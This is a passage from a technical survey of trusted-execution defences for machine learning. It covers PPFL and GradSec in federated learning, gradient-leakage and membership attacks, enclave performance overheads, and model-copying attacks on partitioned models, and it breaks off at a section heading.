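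DarkneTZ was not designed to hide the weights of the early layers. *Amulet* (2025) criticises it for leaving them "completely unprotected", and later attacks on partitions of this kind exploit this exposure.

### Why federated clients see too much

A DarkneTZ phone receives one finished model. In federated learning it receives a new one in every round, and Mo and colleagues built PPFL around this difference. A client that subtracts one global model from the next gets

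$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big(w^k_{t+1} - w_t\big),$$

which is the average of that round's updates. If the client took part in the round, it can subtract its own contribution too. Hiding the last layers still leaves it with the updates to all the others, round after round.

Reconstruction and membership inference draw on opposite ends of the network, so choosing a better block of layers does not solve the problem. It is harder to tell which layers leak private properties. Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, devised two measures of this leakage for each layer. One adapts a measure of how much usable information about a property the gradients contain, and the other tracks how much the gradients change when the property changes.

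PPFL therefore protects all the layers during training. They don't fit in TrustZone together, so it trains them one after another.

### Training one layer at a time

Ordinary training updates the whole network in every step. Greedy layer-wise training, a much older technique, starts with one layer and a small temporary classifier on top of it, and trains the two until they stop improving. It then fixes the layer, adds the next one with a new classifier, and continues. PPFL runs this procedure across many phones, with TrustZone on the phones and Intel SGX on the server. For layer $\ell$ it works as follows:

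1. The clients tell the server how much enclave memory they have. The server designs a network to suit them and admits only clients whose enclave can hold the forward and backward passes of layer $\ell$.
2. The server's enclave sets the layer's starting weights and sends them, encrypted, to the clients' enclaves.
3. Each client runs a batch of its own examples through the finished layers, 1 to $\ell-1$, in the normal world. It copies the result $h_{\ell-1}$ and the correct labels into the enclave.
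4. The enclave runs layer $\ell$ and the temporary classifier, computes the loss and updates both. The client repeats steps 3 and 4 for all its batches, usually several times over.
5. The client's enclave encrypts the layer's new weights, and the normal world uploads the ciphertext.
6. The server's enclave decrypts the weights from all the clients, averages them and sends out the result for another round.
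7. When the layer stops improving, or after a fixed number of rounds, the server releases it from the enclave and sends it to everyone unencrypted. Training moves on to layer $\ell+1$.

The average in step 6 gives every client the same weight, whereas federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples. In the experiments every client had an equal share of the data, so the two methods gave the same average. If the enclaves have enough memory, the clients can train a block of two or more layers together.

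The server can save work by taking the first layers from a public model. These layers stay fixed and contain nothing from the clients, so they need no protection. The phones train only new layers on top.

Training layer by layer sometimes produces a worse model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a nine-layer network called VGG9 reached 74.6% accuracy when each client had pictures of every class. When each client had only two classes, accuracy peaked at about 55% after the second layer, then fell to 38.35% by the end. Mo and colleagues suspect that VGG9's small first layers couldn't capture such varied data. Training in two-layer blocks helped. Skip connections pose another difficulty because they may jump over the layer being trained. Mo and colleagues suggest enclosing each skip connection within a block but did not test this.

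### Why no error signal leaves the enclave

In DarkneTZ, fine-tuning sends an error signal out of the enclave. PPFL avoids this, and the reason follows from the rules of the backward pass. Write $z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$ for the values in layer $\ell$ before the non-linear function, and $\delta_\ell$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_\ell$. For a fully connected layer and one example,

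$$\nabla_{W_\ell} L = \delta_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}, \qquad \delta_{\ell-1} = \big(W_\ell^{\top}\delta_\ell\big)\odot\sigma'(z_{\ell-1}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

To update $W_\ell$, the enclave needs $h_{\ell-1}$, which the normal world has supplied, and $\delta_\ell$, which comes from the temporary classifier above, also in the enclave. It does not need $\delta_{\ell-1}$, which is used only to update layer $\ell-1$, and that layer no longer changes. The backward pass can therefore stop at the enclave's edge.

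DarkneTZ keeps updating the layers outside its enclave, so the enclave has to release $W_\ell^{\top}\delta_\ell$ for the lowest layer it hides. The normal world can then compute the gradient of every exposed layer.

An observer could also recover a gradient by comparing a layer's weights before and after an update. PPFL prevents this by encrypting the layer's weights whenever they are outside an enclave, until training on that layer ends. The observer can then see the finished weights but can't compare them with the starting weights, which came from inside the server's enclave.

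Under PPFL, a phone's operating system can still read its training examples, because they pass through the already trained layers in the normal world.

### Three attacks on CIFAR-10

Mo and colleagues compared PPFL with ordinary federated learning under three published attacks. They ran these tests as simulations on GPUs and used the phone prototype only to measure overhead. The "AlexNet" in the table is a small variant with three convolutional layers. AUC, the measure for property inference, is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen case with the property higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

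| Attack | Measure | Network | Ordinary federated learning | PPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reconstruction | Mean squared error | AlexNet | 0.017 | about 1.3 |
| | | VGG9 | 0.008 | about 1.3 |
| Property inference | AUC | AlexNet | 0.930 | about 0.5 |
| | | VGG9 | 0.862 | about 0.5 |
| Membership inference | Precision | AlexNet | 0.874 | 0.506 |
| | | VGG9 | 0.765 | 0.507 |

The reconstruction attack comes from Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, who recovered images accurate to the pixel and texts that matched word for word. The attacker has a gradient $g$ and looks for an example that would have produced it:

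$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\; \big\| \nabla_\theta L(x, y) - g \big\|^2 .$$

PPFL hides $g$, so the search had nothing to match and returned only noise. The property attack also fails because it needs the victim's gradients.

Any system that hid the gradients would get these same two results, which confirm that the attacks fail without the gradients. PPFL's entries for these results are rounded and have no confidence intervals, unlike the rest of the table. The simulation left out the enclave, which determines whether an attacker can get the gradients anyway.

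The membership test is more informative because its attacker has every trained layer except the last. PPFL keeps the last layer and its outputs in the client's enclave after training, and the attack's precision fell to the level of random guessing. The last layer has to stay protected on every phone that has a copy of the model, for as long as the model is in use. A phone without an enclave can't safely hold the complete model.

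A useful classifier must also reveal at least its predicted class, and some membership attacks use only that. PPFL's tests include none of these attacks. *Res-MIA* (2026) presents a membership attack on federated models that requires no training of its own and uses only the final global model.

Mo and colleagues also did not try to infer properties from the released layers, each of which results from many rounds of training on everyone's data. An attacker could train similar layers on their own datasets, with and without some property, and then train a classifier to distinguish the resulting weights. This would probably be harder than using gradients from a single round, but it doesn't require breaking into an enclave. Mo and colleagues write that PPFL guarantees "full" privacy, but their experiments support a narrower claim about three specific attacks.

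### What PPFL takes for granted

The threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks and software flaws in the enclaves. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa later wrote that research on federated learning had not sufficiently examined such weaknesses in server-side enclaves.

PPFL also assumes that the server's owner and the clients follow the protocol. This assumption matters on the server because, in the published algorithm, the enclave sets the starting weights and does the averaging, but the normal world selects the clients and counts the rounds. A dishonest server could select one client, stop after one round, and have the enclave release that client's weights as a finished layer. To isolate the client's update, the server would still need the starting weights, which it might know if training began from a public model.

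Moving these decisions into the enclave would help if clients could check that the enclave had made them. Takagi and Hasegawa, who do consider malicious servers, have the enclave issue evidence that includes a hash of its code and the results of its computation, so that clients can audit what the server did.

Clients can also cheat, because their examples and labels come from the normal world, where a phone's owner could supply false ones while the code in the enclave runs correctly. Mo and colleagues leave such poisoning attacks for future work. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) uses attestation against participants who send false updates, but attesting the training code can't establish that the training data are genuine.

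The prototype is less complete than the design. Mo and colleagues wrote the encryption keys directly into the enclave code instead of having the enclaves attest and agree on keys. They argue that key exchange is rare enough to have a negligible effect on running time. Fixed keys are reasonable for measuring speed, but they leave out the step that would assure a client it was talking to a real enclave. The prototype encrypts data with AES-CBC, which on its own doesn't reveal tampering, unlike the AES-GCM used in Yerbabuena. A single development board ran all the clients in turn.

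Finally, the largest layer has to fit in the enclave. Mo and colleagues say this holds for the networks now used in federated learning, but the last layers of VGG16, one of the networks they tested, were too big for the board's secure memory. To measure the overhead of training those layers, they reduced the batch to one image and shrank the layers, cutting one from 4,096 neurons to 1,024.

### Shielding separate layers with GradSec

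PPFL takes at least three times as long as ordinary federated learning to train every layer. Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022) designed GradSec to avoid this delay by training the whole network at once and hiding only the layers that matter most. Their paper, *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, starts from a limitation of DarkneTZ, which can shield only consecutive layers. To protect an early layer against reconstruction and the last layer against membership inference, DarkneTZ must also enclose every layer in between.

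In its static mode, GradSec can enclose layers that aren't next to each other. In the main test network, a version of LeNet-5 with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, it hides layers 2 and 5. In its dynamic mode, GradSec moves a window of adjacent layers around the network from round to round. The server sets the window's size and the share of rounds it spends in each position.

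Ait Messaoud and colleagues assume that the server is already secure and that the attacker is on the client and fully controls its operating system. To simulate the enclave in their attack tests, they deleted the gradients of the layers it would hide from the attacker's data, then measured how well the attacks worked with the remaining gradients.

Deleting these gradients assumes that the attacker can't work them out, but with a single hidden layer they can. Suppose that only layer 2 is in the enclave and that the network uses ReLU. Layer 3 runs in the normal world, so its weights $W_3$, its error $\delta_3$ and its input $h_2$ are all visible there. So is $h_1$, the output of layer 1. ReLU's derivative is 1 where $h_2$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The rules of the backward pass then give the hidden gradient:

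$$\nabla_{W_2} L = \Big[\big(W_3^{\top}\delta_3\big)\odot \sigma'(z_2)\Big]\, h_1^{\top}.$$

Every term on the right is available outside the enclave. The same is true for convolutional layers. The enclave hides the weights of layer 2, but it doesn't hide their gradient from anyone who can read the normal world's memory. A window of two adjacent layers resists this particular calculation, because the representation passed between them never leaves the enclave.

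The reconstruction test has a simpler problem. If layer 1 runs in the normal world, the training pictures must be there too. GradSec keeps them in secure storage between uses, but malware that fully controls the operating system could copy them during training, so it would not need to reconstruct them from gradients.

### How much a partial shield helps

Even assuming an attacker cannot obtain the hidden gradients, GradSec's results are weaker than those of DarkneTZ and PPFL. In LeNet-5, hiding the last layer lowered the AUC of membership inference from 0.95 to 0.85, and hiding the last four layers lowered it only a little further. DarkneTZ had reported that hiding one layer reduced the attack's precision to the level of random guessing. The studies used different networks and measures, but the attack tested against GradSec could evidently use the gradients of the exposed layers.

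The AlexNet figures show how much such results depend on which gradients the attacker uses. With all three fully connected layers hidden, an attacker using the convolutional layers' gradients reached an AUC of 0.59. With only the first of the three hidden, an attacker using the gradients of the other two reached 0.56. Ait Messaoud and colleagues present hiding that one layer as sufficient, but the second attacker also has the convolutional layers' gradients and could reach at least 0.59 by using them.

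Property inference was the hardest attack to stop. On a collection of face photographs, its AUC was 0.99 with nothing hidden.

| Hidden layers in LeNet-5 | AUC of property inference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Layer 4 | 0.99 |
| Layers 3 and 4 | 0.99 |
| Layers 3 to 5 | 0.95 |
| Layers 2 to 5 | 0.85 |
| Moving window of two layers | 0.78 |
| Moving window of three layers | 0.77 |
| Moving window of four layers | 0.80 |

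The moving window did better than a fixed block twice its size, apparently because it left gaps in every part of the attacker's record. But an AUC of 0.78 is still well above the 0.5 of random guessing, and the attacker filled the gaps crudely, with average values. Luo, Yau and Song warn in *SVDefense* that adversaries who know the details of a defence can easily bypass many existing protections against gradient inversion. An attacker who knew how the window moved could train a classifier for each position.

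The best two-layer window also exposes the layers that matter for the other attacks. It protects layers 1 and 2 in 20% of rounds, layers 2 and 3 in 10%, layers 3 and 4 in 60%, and layers 4 and 5 in 10%. Layer 5, where the membership signal is strongest, is therefore exposed in 90% of rounds, and layer 2 in 70%. Ait Messaoud and colleagues classify membership inference and reconstruction as attacks that need only one round. Whoever runs the server would have to choose between the static and dynamic settings based on which attack is the greater concern.

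Work on the attacks also suggests that leaving layers exposed is risky. *Deep leakage from gradients* (2023), which shares its title with the paper by Zhu and colleagues, stresses that dividing gradients to expose a fully connected layer's input works wherever the layer sits in the network. A later layer's input is an intermediate representation, which an attacker may be able to turn back into a picture. In tests of *BlindFL* (2025), a system in which each client sends only some of its layers, reconstructions got visibly worse as more layers' gradients were missing. This gradual decline fits GradSec's results better than the idea that one or two layers are decisive.

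The margin may be smaller still for language models. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that recovers large batches of text exactly, and concludes that receiving a gradient from a recent model is essentially the same as receiving the data. The attack gets stronger as models' internal vectors get longer. PPFL hides every gradient, which would also stop this attack if the layers fitted in the enclave, but neither PPFL nor GradSec was tested on text.

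### Designs since 2024

Some newer designs select parts of layers instead of whole ones. *SelTZ* (2024) puts only the most sensitive subset of each layer's data in TrustZone and leaves the rest of the layer outside. *SelectiveShield* (2025) makes a similar selection for federated learning without using enclaves at all. Each client identifies its sensitive parameters with Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter. The clients then agree on a division into three groups:

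- They encrypt the parameters that are critical for everyone, using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers it can't read.
- They keep personal parameters on the device and never send them.
- They add differential-privacy noise to the remainder before uploading it.

SelectiveShield still assumes that the one server holding the decryption key is honest. PPFL gives the corresponding role to an enclave.

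*LATTEO* (2025) deals with asynchronous federated learning, in which the server updates the model without waiting for a full round of clients. It demonstrates a reconstruction attack in this setting and proposes a defence that combines trusted execution with obfuscation. Mo and Haddadi proposed a similar combination, an enclave with noise, in 2019.

Other work concentrates on the server's enclave. Loading every client's full model into it takes time, and Takagi and Hasegawa describe a shortcut called a homomorphic one-time pad. Client $i$ adds a secret random vector $r_i$ to its update $x_i$ and sends the sum to the server's normal world, which adds up the masked updates from all the clients. The enclave can generate each $r_i$ from a short key that it shares with the client, so it only has to supply the total of the masks:

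$$\sum_i (x_i + r_i) - \sum_i r_i = \sum_i x_i .$$

The server's owner can see the sum of the updates but no individual update. PPFL reveals less, since it keeps even the average encrypted until a layer has finished training. *DIST-FL* (2026) also addresses aggregation in server enclaves and considers malicious servers. In both designs the server's enclave protects clients' updates from the server's owner, but someone who controls a client phone's operating system can still read its gradients unless the phone has its own enclave.

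## What does it cost to run layers inside an enclave?

Published slowdowns for the designs described so far range from under 10% to the factor of 50 that Zhang and colleagues cite for a whole model. Much of the difference depends on whether the layers fit in protected memory and on what the researchers compared the enclave with.

### Where the time goes

The biggest slowdown often comes from losing the GPU. SGX and TrustZone protect code only on the main processor, so every layer in the enclave runs there, while a GPU could do thousands of the layer's multiplications at once. Origami ran VGG-19 15 times faster than an SGX enclave by sending the heavy multiplications to a GPU, which gives a rough idea of the slowdown.

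Memory encryption adds much less overhead, since it only makes each access to main memory a little slower. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the language model Llama 2 on a recent Intel server processor, with as much protected memory for SGX as the machine allowed. SGX added 4.8 to 6.2% overhead and TDX 5.5 to 10.7%. Some of TDX's overhead comes from virtualization rather than security, since an ordinary virtual machine on the same processor added 1.8 to 5.4%.

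Paging can add far more time. When enclave code needs a page that is not in protected memory, SGX encrypts an older page and moves it out, then brings in the new one, decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it. Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, using the image classifier VGG-16 on rented cloud machines. On the smallest machine, with 28 MB of protected memory and one virtual processor core, classifying a picture took 84.6 seconds inside the enclave and 3.2 seconds outside, a slowdown of nearly 27 times.

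The slowdown came mainly from the way the software, Darknet, computes a convolution. Darknet copies overlapping patches of the input into one large matrix, which in VGG-16 is nine times the size of the input, and multiplies it by the filters. It computes the output one row at a time and reads the whole matrix for each row. If the matrix is even slightly too big for the enclave, its first pages have already been evicted by the time they are needed for the next row. Layer 8, which has a 31 MB matrix, caused 1.83 million page evictions and took 17.6 seconds in the 28 MB enclave. In a 168 MB enclave with eight cores, it caused 1,700 evictions and took 0.3 seconds. At 4 KB a page, 1.83 million evictions amount to about 7.5 GB, more than 200 times the size of the matrix.

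Truong and colleagues avoided most of this by dividing the input into horizontal strips and processing one strip at a time. Together with smaller weights, this cut the running time of the whole model to 3.5 seconds, 9% slower than outside the enclave, while keeping every layer inside. The 9% somewhat understates the slowdown from the enclave, because the version outside still used the original code. On the three convolutional layers with the largest inputs, the new code in the small enclave was faster than the old code outside.

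Decryption is another source of delay. An encrypted model has to be decrypted before use, and an enclave too small to keep the decrypted copy has to repeat the work for every request. This slows large fully connected layers most, because they use each weight only once, while a convolutional layer applies each weight at many places in the image. Fully connected layers therefore do little computation relative to the time spent decrypting their weights. To reduce this delay, Truong and colleagues stored each weight with fewer bits and compressed the result.

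In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis measured the slowdown from paging separately from the slowdown from loading models. Their desktop processor had about 100 MB of usable protected memory, and the supporting software took up 59 MB of it. With the models already in memory, small ones slowed down only a little. EfficientNet V2, which needs about five times the available space, took 3.65 times as long as without SGX. Loading and decrypting a large model from disk for every request multiplied the time by a further 3.8 to 6.2.

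InferONNX cuts a model into pieces that each fit in the enclave, 77 of them for EfficientNet V2, then loads, decrypts and runs them in turn. Every piece runs inside the enclave, so this division exposes no layers to the normal world. Compared with loading the whole model from disk, it made EfficientNet V2 about four times faster and two medium-sized models about 1.5 times faster, but hardly changed the speed of the smallest ones. The published ratios, when combined, imply that the divided EfficientNet V2 would still take roughly 3.5 to 5.6 times as long as an unprotected copy held in memory.

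Starting an enclave also takes time. In *Secure MLaaS with Temper*, Li, Li and Gao (2023) found that the server's part of attestation took a few hundred milliseconds, usually several times longer than classifying a picture with a medium-sized network. For the much larger ResNet-152, loading the weights took longer than running the network. Together with paging, these delays made a service that built a new enclave for each user 5 to 25 times slower than an unprotected one. Temper keeps its enclaves running between users and spreads a large model over several of them, which reduced the slowdown to at most 2.1 times.

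The last source of delay is switching into and out of the enclave. Each time a program leaves an SGX enclave, for instance to read a file, the processor saves the enclave's state and clears its caches. A single switch takes little time, but some programs make many of them.

### What a partition saves

Suppose a partition keeps a fraction $f$ of the computation inside, and that the enclave is $s$ times slower than the hardware outside. The running time, as a multiple of the unprotected time, is

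$$(1-f) + s f = 1 + f(s-1).$$

Yerbabuena's partition of the Darknet Reference Model leaves 20.88% of the computation in the enclave. If $s$ is 50, this reduces the slowdown from 50 times to about 11. The slowdown is about 6 times for Extraction, with 10.9% of the computation inside, and nearly 16 times for DenseNet, with 30.3% inside. Even a small protected share therefore takes up most of the running time when the alternative is a fast GPU. Compared with an ordinary processor, where $s$ might be 1.3, the Darknet Reference Model would be only 6% slower.

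The formula leaves out memory, where a partition can help even more. Fewer layers inside the enclave means fewer weights to decrypt, and if the protected layers now fit without paging, $s$ also falls. But a partition adds switches, and the enclave has to copy an intermediate representation at each crossing. A single block at the front or back of the network needs only one crossing per request, but a design that sends work out from every layer needs many, and fresh masks add further overhead.

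Crossing the enclave boundary seems to take little time for a single block. In the larger model that Wang and Habib tested with Split Inference, moving intermediate and final results between the parts took about 0.3 seconds of the 59 needed for one request.

### Why the published percentages don't line up

The table below shows published overheads, converted to multiples of each study's baseline. Infenclave is the part of Yerbabuena that serves requests in the cloud.

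| Study | Hardware | Model | Inside the enclave | Baseline | Time, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, original code | SGX, 28 MB | VGG-16 | Whole model | Same machine, no enclave | 26.7 |
| Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, model in memory | SGX, about 100 MB | EfficientNet V2 | Whole model | Same processor, no enclave | 3.65 |
| Gu and colleagues, Infenclave | SGX | ImageNet classifier | Ten layers | CPU | 1.075 |
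| Wang and Habib, Split Inference | Emulated RISC-V machine | MobileNet V1, three sizes | First and last layers | Same emulator, no enclave | 1.71 to 5.30 |
| Mo and colleagues, PPFL | TrustZone, 16 MiB | Small classifiers, in training | One layer at a time | Layer-wise training, no enclave | Up to 1.15 (CPU time) |

Infenclave's 7.5% slowdown is far smaller than a slowdown of 50 times, but Gu and colleagues measured it against a CPU. A cloud customer would probably have used a GPU otherwise, and the 7.5% leaves out the speed lost by not using one. Running ten layers in the enclave also doesn't match any of the cuts that Gu and colleagues recommend, which fall after layers 3, 4 and 21. Infenclave's first request was 9.25 times slower than its second, most likely because the enclave first had to load and decrypt its part of the model. This delay matters much more for a service that starts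 a new enclave for each customer than for one that runs all day.

Split Inference has the opposite problem, since its overheads of 71% to 430% are a poor measure of how much enclaves slow a model down. Wang and Habib used an emulator, which imitates one processor in software on another, and encrypting the picture and sending it to the first enclave took about 22 seconds whatever the size of the model. That delay accounts for most of the 71% overhead on the largest model, which took 34.7 seconds without enclaves, and nearly all of the 430% on the smallest, which took 5.2 seconds. Without that step, the overheads would be about 9%, 5% and 2%, from the largest model to the smallest. A real processor might encrypt the picture far more quickly, which would change both the percentages and their order.

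Wang and Habib conclude that Split Inference outperforms the best earlier systems, for which they quote overheads of 142% to 577%. But those overheads were measured on VGG-16 and AlexNet, while their own were measured on MobileNet. Each percentage also depends on the speed of the unprotected version, so the comparison can't show which design is faster.

DarkneTZ's figures are closer to PPFL's because both run on phone-class hardware with TrustZone. Mo and colleagues report that DarkneTZ adds at most 10% overhead in processor time, memory and energy. Only the last layers run in the enclave, and these are a small part of a big network.

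### How PPFL can cost 15% and more than double the time

Mo and colleagues report that PPFL adds up to about 15% to a client's processor time, 18% to its memory use and 21% to its energy use. They also report that a round of training on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, took 6,497 seconds instead of 2,702, an increase of 140%. The two results have different baselines. The first three figures compare one step of layer-wise training inside TrustZone with the same step outside it, so they measure the enclave alone. The round times compare layer-wise training with ordinary training of the whole network.

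The extra work follows from two formulas in the paper. Let $F_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ be the costs of the forward and backward passes through layer $\ell$, and let $F_c$ and $B_c$ be the same costs for the classifier on top. Ordinary training of $L$ layers costs, for each batch,

$$C_{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(F_\ell + B_\ell) + F_c + B_c .$$

To train layer $\ell$ alone, the phone runs the forward pass through layers 1 to $\ell$, but the backward pass only through layer $\ell$ and the classifier. Adding up all the layers gives

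$$C_{\text{layer-wise}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}F_k + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}B_\ell + L\,(F_c + B_c).$$

Each formula is then multiplied by the number of batches and the number of passes through the data, on the assumption that every layer gets as much training as the whole network would. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(L-\ell)F_\ell + (L-1)(F_c+B_c).$$

The first term is the repeated forward passes through finished layers, and the second is the repeated training of temporary classifiers.

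Suppose a model has five equal layers, each taking 1 unit of compute for a forward pass and 2 for a backward pass, and a classifier that takes as much compute as a layer. Ordinary training takes $5 \times 3 + 3 = 18$ units. Layer-wise training takes $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$ units for the forward passes, 10 for the backward passes and 15 for the classifiers, for a total of 40. A 15% enclave overhead raises this to 46, about 2.6 times the ordinary total. Of the 28 extra units, 22 come from training layer by layer and 6 from the enclave.

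The overhead of training layer by layer grows with depth. Ten layers of the same kind would take 33 units in ordinary training and 105 layer by layer. Finished layers no longer change, so a phone could store their output for each example instead of recomputing it. This would reduce the five-layer network's total from 40 units to 30, but the phone would need room for the stored outputs.

The measured times rise with depth too. The column for PPFL adds up one round for each layer and one for the final classifier.

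| Network | Ordinary federated learning | PPFL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2,702 s | 6,497 s | 2.4 |
| AlexNet | 3,793 s | 14,316 s | 3.8 |
| VGG9 | 2,890 s | 21,924 s | 7.6 |

Nearly all of this time is spent training on the phone. Mo and colleagues used batches of a single image so that every layer would fit in the enclave. Larger batches shortened the rounds for networks small enough to allow them. A phone doesn't have to take part in every stage, and each of LeNet's four stages took between 965 and 2,324 seconds, less than one ordinary round. The phone's owner may therefore notice little difference, even though the finished model takes much longer to produce.

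Taking the early layers from a public model avoids most of the extra work. When the phone trained only new final layers on top of MobileNetV2 or a shrunken VGG16, the enclave added at most 6.9% to processor time, 1.3% to memory and 5.5% to energy.

### When layer-wise training saves traffic

PPFL can need less communication than ordinary federated learning, because a network often becomes fairly accurate before all its layers are trained. Mo and colleagues ran ordinary federated learning for 150 rounds, then measured how much communication PPFL needed to reach the same accuracy. The table gives PPFL's communication as a multiple of the amount used by ordinary federated learning.

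| Network | Classes on each client | Rounds | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | All | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| LeNet | Two | Never matched | Never matched |
| AlexNet | All | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| AlexNet | Two | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| VGG9 | All | 1.14 | 2.87 |
| VGG9 | Two | 0.24 | 0.60 |

According to the paper's summary, PPFL uses "a similar amount of network traffic (1.002×)". This is the average over the five cases in which PPFL reached the target accuracy. One used nearly three times the ordinary traffic, and the other four used about 40 to 60% of it. The average excludes LeNet with two classes per client, where PPFL stopped at 95.99% accuracy, short of the 97.06% target.

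VGG9's traffic rose because of the temporary classifiers. Its first layers have few filters but produce large feature maps, so a fully connected classifier attached to them needs a very large number of weights, which every client must download and upload. Sending the model out took 354 seconds in total, compared with 14 in ordinary training. Training two layers at a time cut traffic from 2.87 to 1.07 times the ordinary amount. Across AlexNet and VGG9, it also raised the enclave's largest memory overhead from 18% to 33% and lowered the largest energy overhead from 21% to 14%.

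The accuracy targets were also quite low. VGG9's was 63%, and Mo and colleagues note that either method could reach about 85% on these pictures with more rounds. Low targets favour PPFL because it can meet them with its first layer or two, so a developer who wanted the most accurate model would probably see smaller savings.

### Federated learning in confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines have enough memory to hold the whole network, so they don't need layer-wise training. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, trained two image classifiers on three clients and a server, each a separate Intel machine with TDX and no GPU. One hundred rounds of ResNet-18 on handwritten digits took 60 minutes without protection, 65 with TDX, and 68 with TDX and encrypted network connections. MobileNetV3-Small,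 a smaller network, slowed the most. On the same digits, its training time rose from 53 minutes to 78, or about 1.5 times as long. In the other five combinations of network and data, TDX with encrypted connections added 13 to 25%.

Casella compares these times with earlier ones from SGX, where full protection made training 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, and attributes TDX's advantage to the constant switches in and out of an SGX enclave. The detailed timings suggest that much of the difference came instead from Gramine, a layer of software that intercepts system calls and let the training program run under SGX without being rewritten. With ResNet-18, running Gramine outside an enclave added 75 to 98 minutes, and turning on SGX added another 3 to 17. With MobileNetV3-Small, SGX itself added about half an hour, roughly as much as Gramine did in two of the three tests. The SGX machines also had processors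 two generations older, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

### Language models in TDX and on confidential GPUs

Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX added 5.5 to 10.7% overhead to language models on one processor and 12 to 24% on two. The link between the two processors encrypts all traffic, and TDX's drivers could not reliably keep data in the memory nearest to the processor using it. These overheads, like Infenclave's, are relative to a CPU baseline.

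Chrapek and colleagues found that using the TEE built into Nvidia's H100 GPU reduced throughput (tokens generated per second) by 4 to 8%. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the newer H200.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger slowdowns on a rented H100. The wait for the first token rose by 21.8% with Mistral-7B and by 27.8% with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the protected throughput instead of the unprotected throughput. Mistral's throughput actually fell by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and Qwen's fell by 17.5%. The protected Qwen server also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so an operator who tested it only under light load would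 buy too few machines.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai offer an explanation for such differences. They used B200 GPUs, a later generation than the H100. The GPU calculates as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, but communication is slower because the processor has to send instructions to the GPU through an encrypted channel. Each instruction to start a small piece of work took 3.5 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. A language model can need about 180 of these instructions for each step that produces a token. In a simple test that sent them one by one, each step took 2.4 times as long as in normal mode. Recording the whole sequence once and sending it as a single instruction reduced this to 1.04 times.

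Standard serving software does something in between. With one common program, the delay was about 2.3 milliseconds per step, which lengthened the step by 50% with a small batch but would matter less with a large one. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1 to 3% with tuned software, compared with 30 to 40% for untuned software on the same hardware. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so their higher figures could come from the software, the older GPU or both.

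Encrypting traffic between GPUs took 10 to 18% of the links' bandwidth, and tuning cannot remove this loss. A large model spread over eight GPUs lost about 3% of its throughput when generating long answers but about 14% when generating short ones, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. Training, which exchanges data at every step, lost 10 to 13% on eight GPUs.

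## Can an attacker reconstruct the hidden layers from the exposed ones?

A partition protects a model only if the layers outside the enclave don't reveal the layers inside. DarkneTZ withstood the attack it was tested against, but that attack didn't use public models. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker start from a public pre-trained model. With that model and a few hundred queries, the attacker could usually build a copy almost as accurate as the original.

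The attacker is the phone's owner, who wants either the model or facts about its training data. The enclave returns only the predicted label, which seems realistic for phone apps. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the device, and all returned labels without confidence scores.

### Five designs, one attack

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems from 2018 to 2023 and sorted ten of them into five families by what they put in the enclave. They then tested one system from each family, using the settings its own paper recommends:

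- DarkneTZ hides the deep layers, those nearest the output. In this test it hid only the last one.
- Serdab hides the shallow layers, in this case the first four.
- Magnitude hides the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, together with the ReLU layers. A network's accuracy collapses when these few weights are disturbed.
- SOTER hides a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number.
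- ShadowNet hides the non-linear layers and disguises the weights of all the others before sending them to the GPU.

Yerbabuena and Origami belong to Serdab's family and PPFL to DarkneTZ's, but Zhang and colleagues attacked none of these three.

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture as the victim, and overwrites its weights with the victim's wherever those are exposed. The hidden parts keep their public values.
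2. The attacker sends pictures to the protected model, records the labels, and trains the copy on them. The number of queries is under 1% of the size of the training set. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training pictures, this means fewer than five queries per class.
3. To find out whether a given picture was in the training data, the attacker runs a membership inference attack on the copy. The enclave hides the original's confidence scores, but the copy's scores are fully visible.

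If $m$ is 1 for every exposed weight and 0 for every hidden one, the copy starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = m \odot \theta_{\text{victim}} + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{public}} .$$

Against ShadowNet the attacker has to undo the disguise first, which the public model also makes possible.

In the third step, the attacker also has other pictures from the same collection as the training data, and uses them to train the classifier that separates members from non-members.

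### How good the copies were

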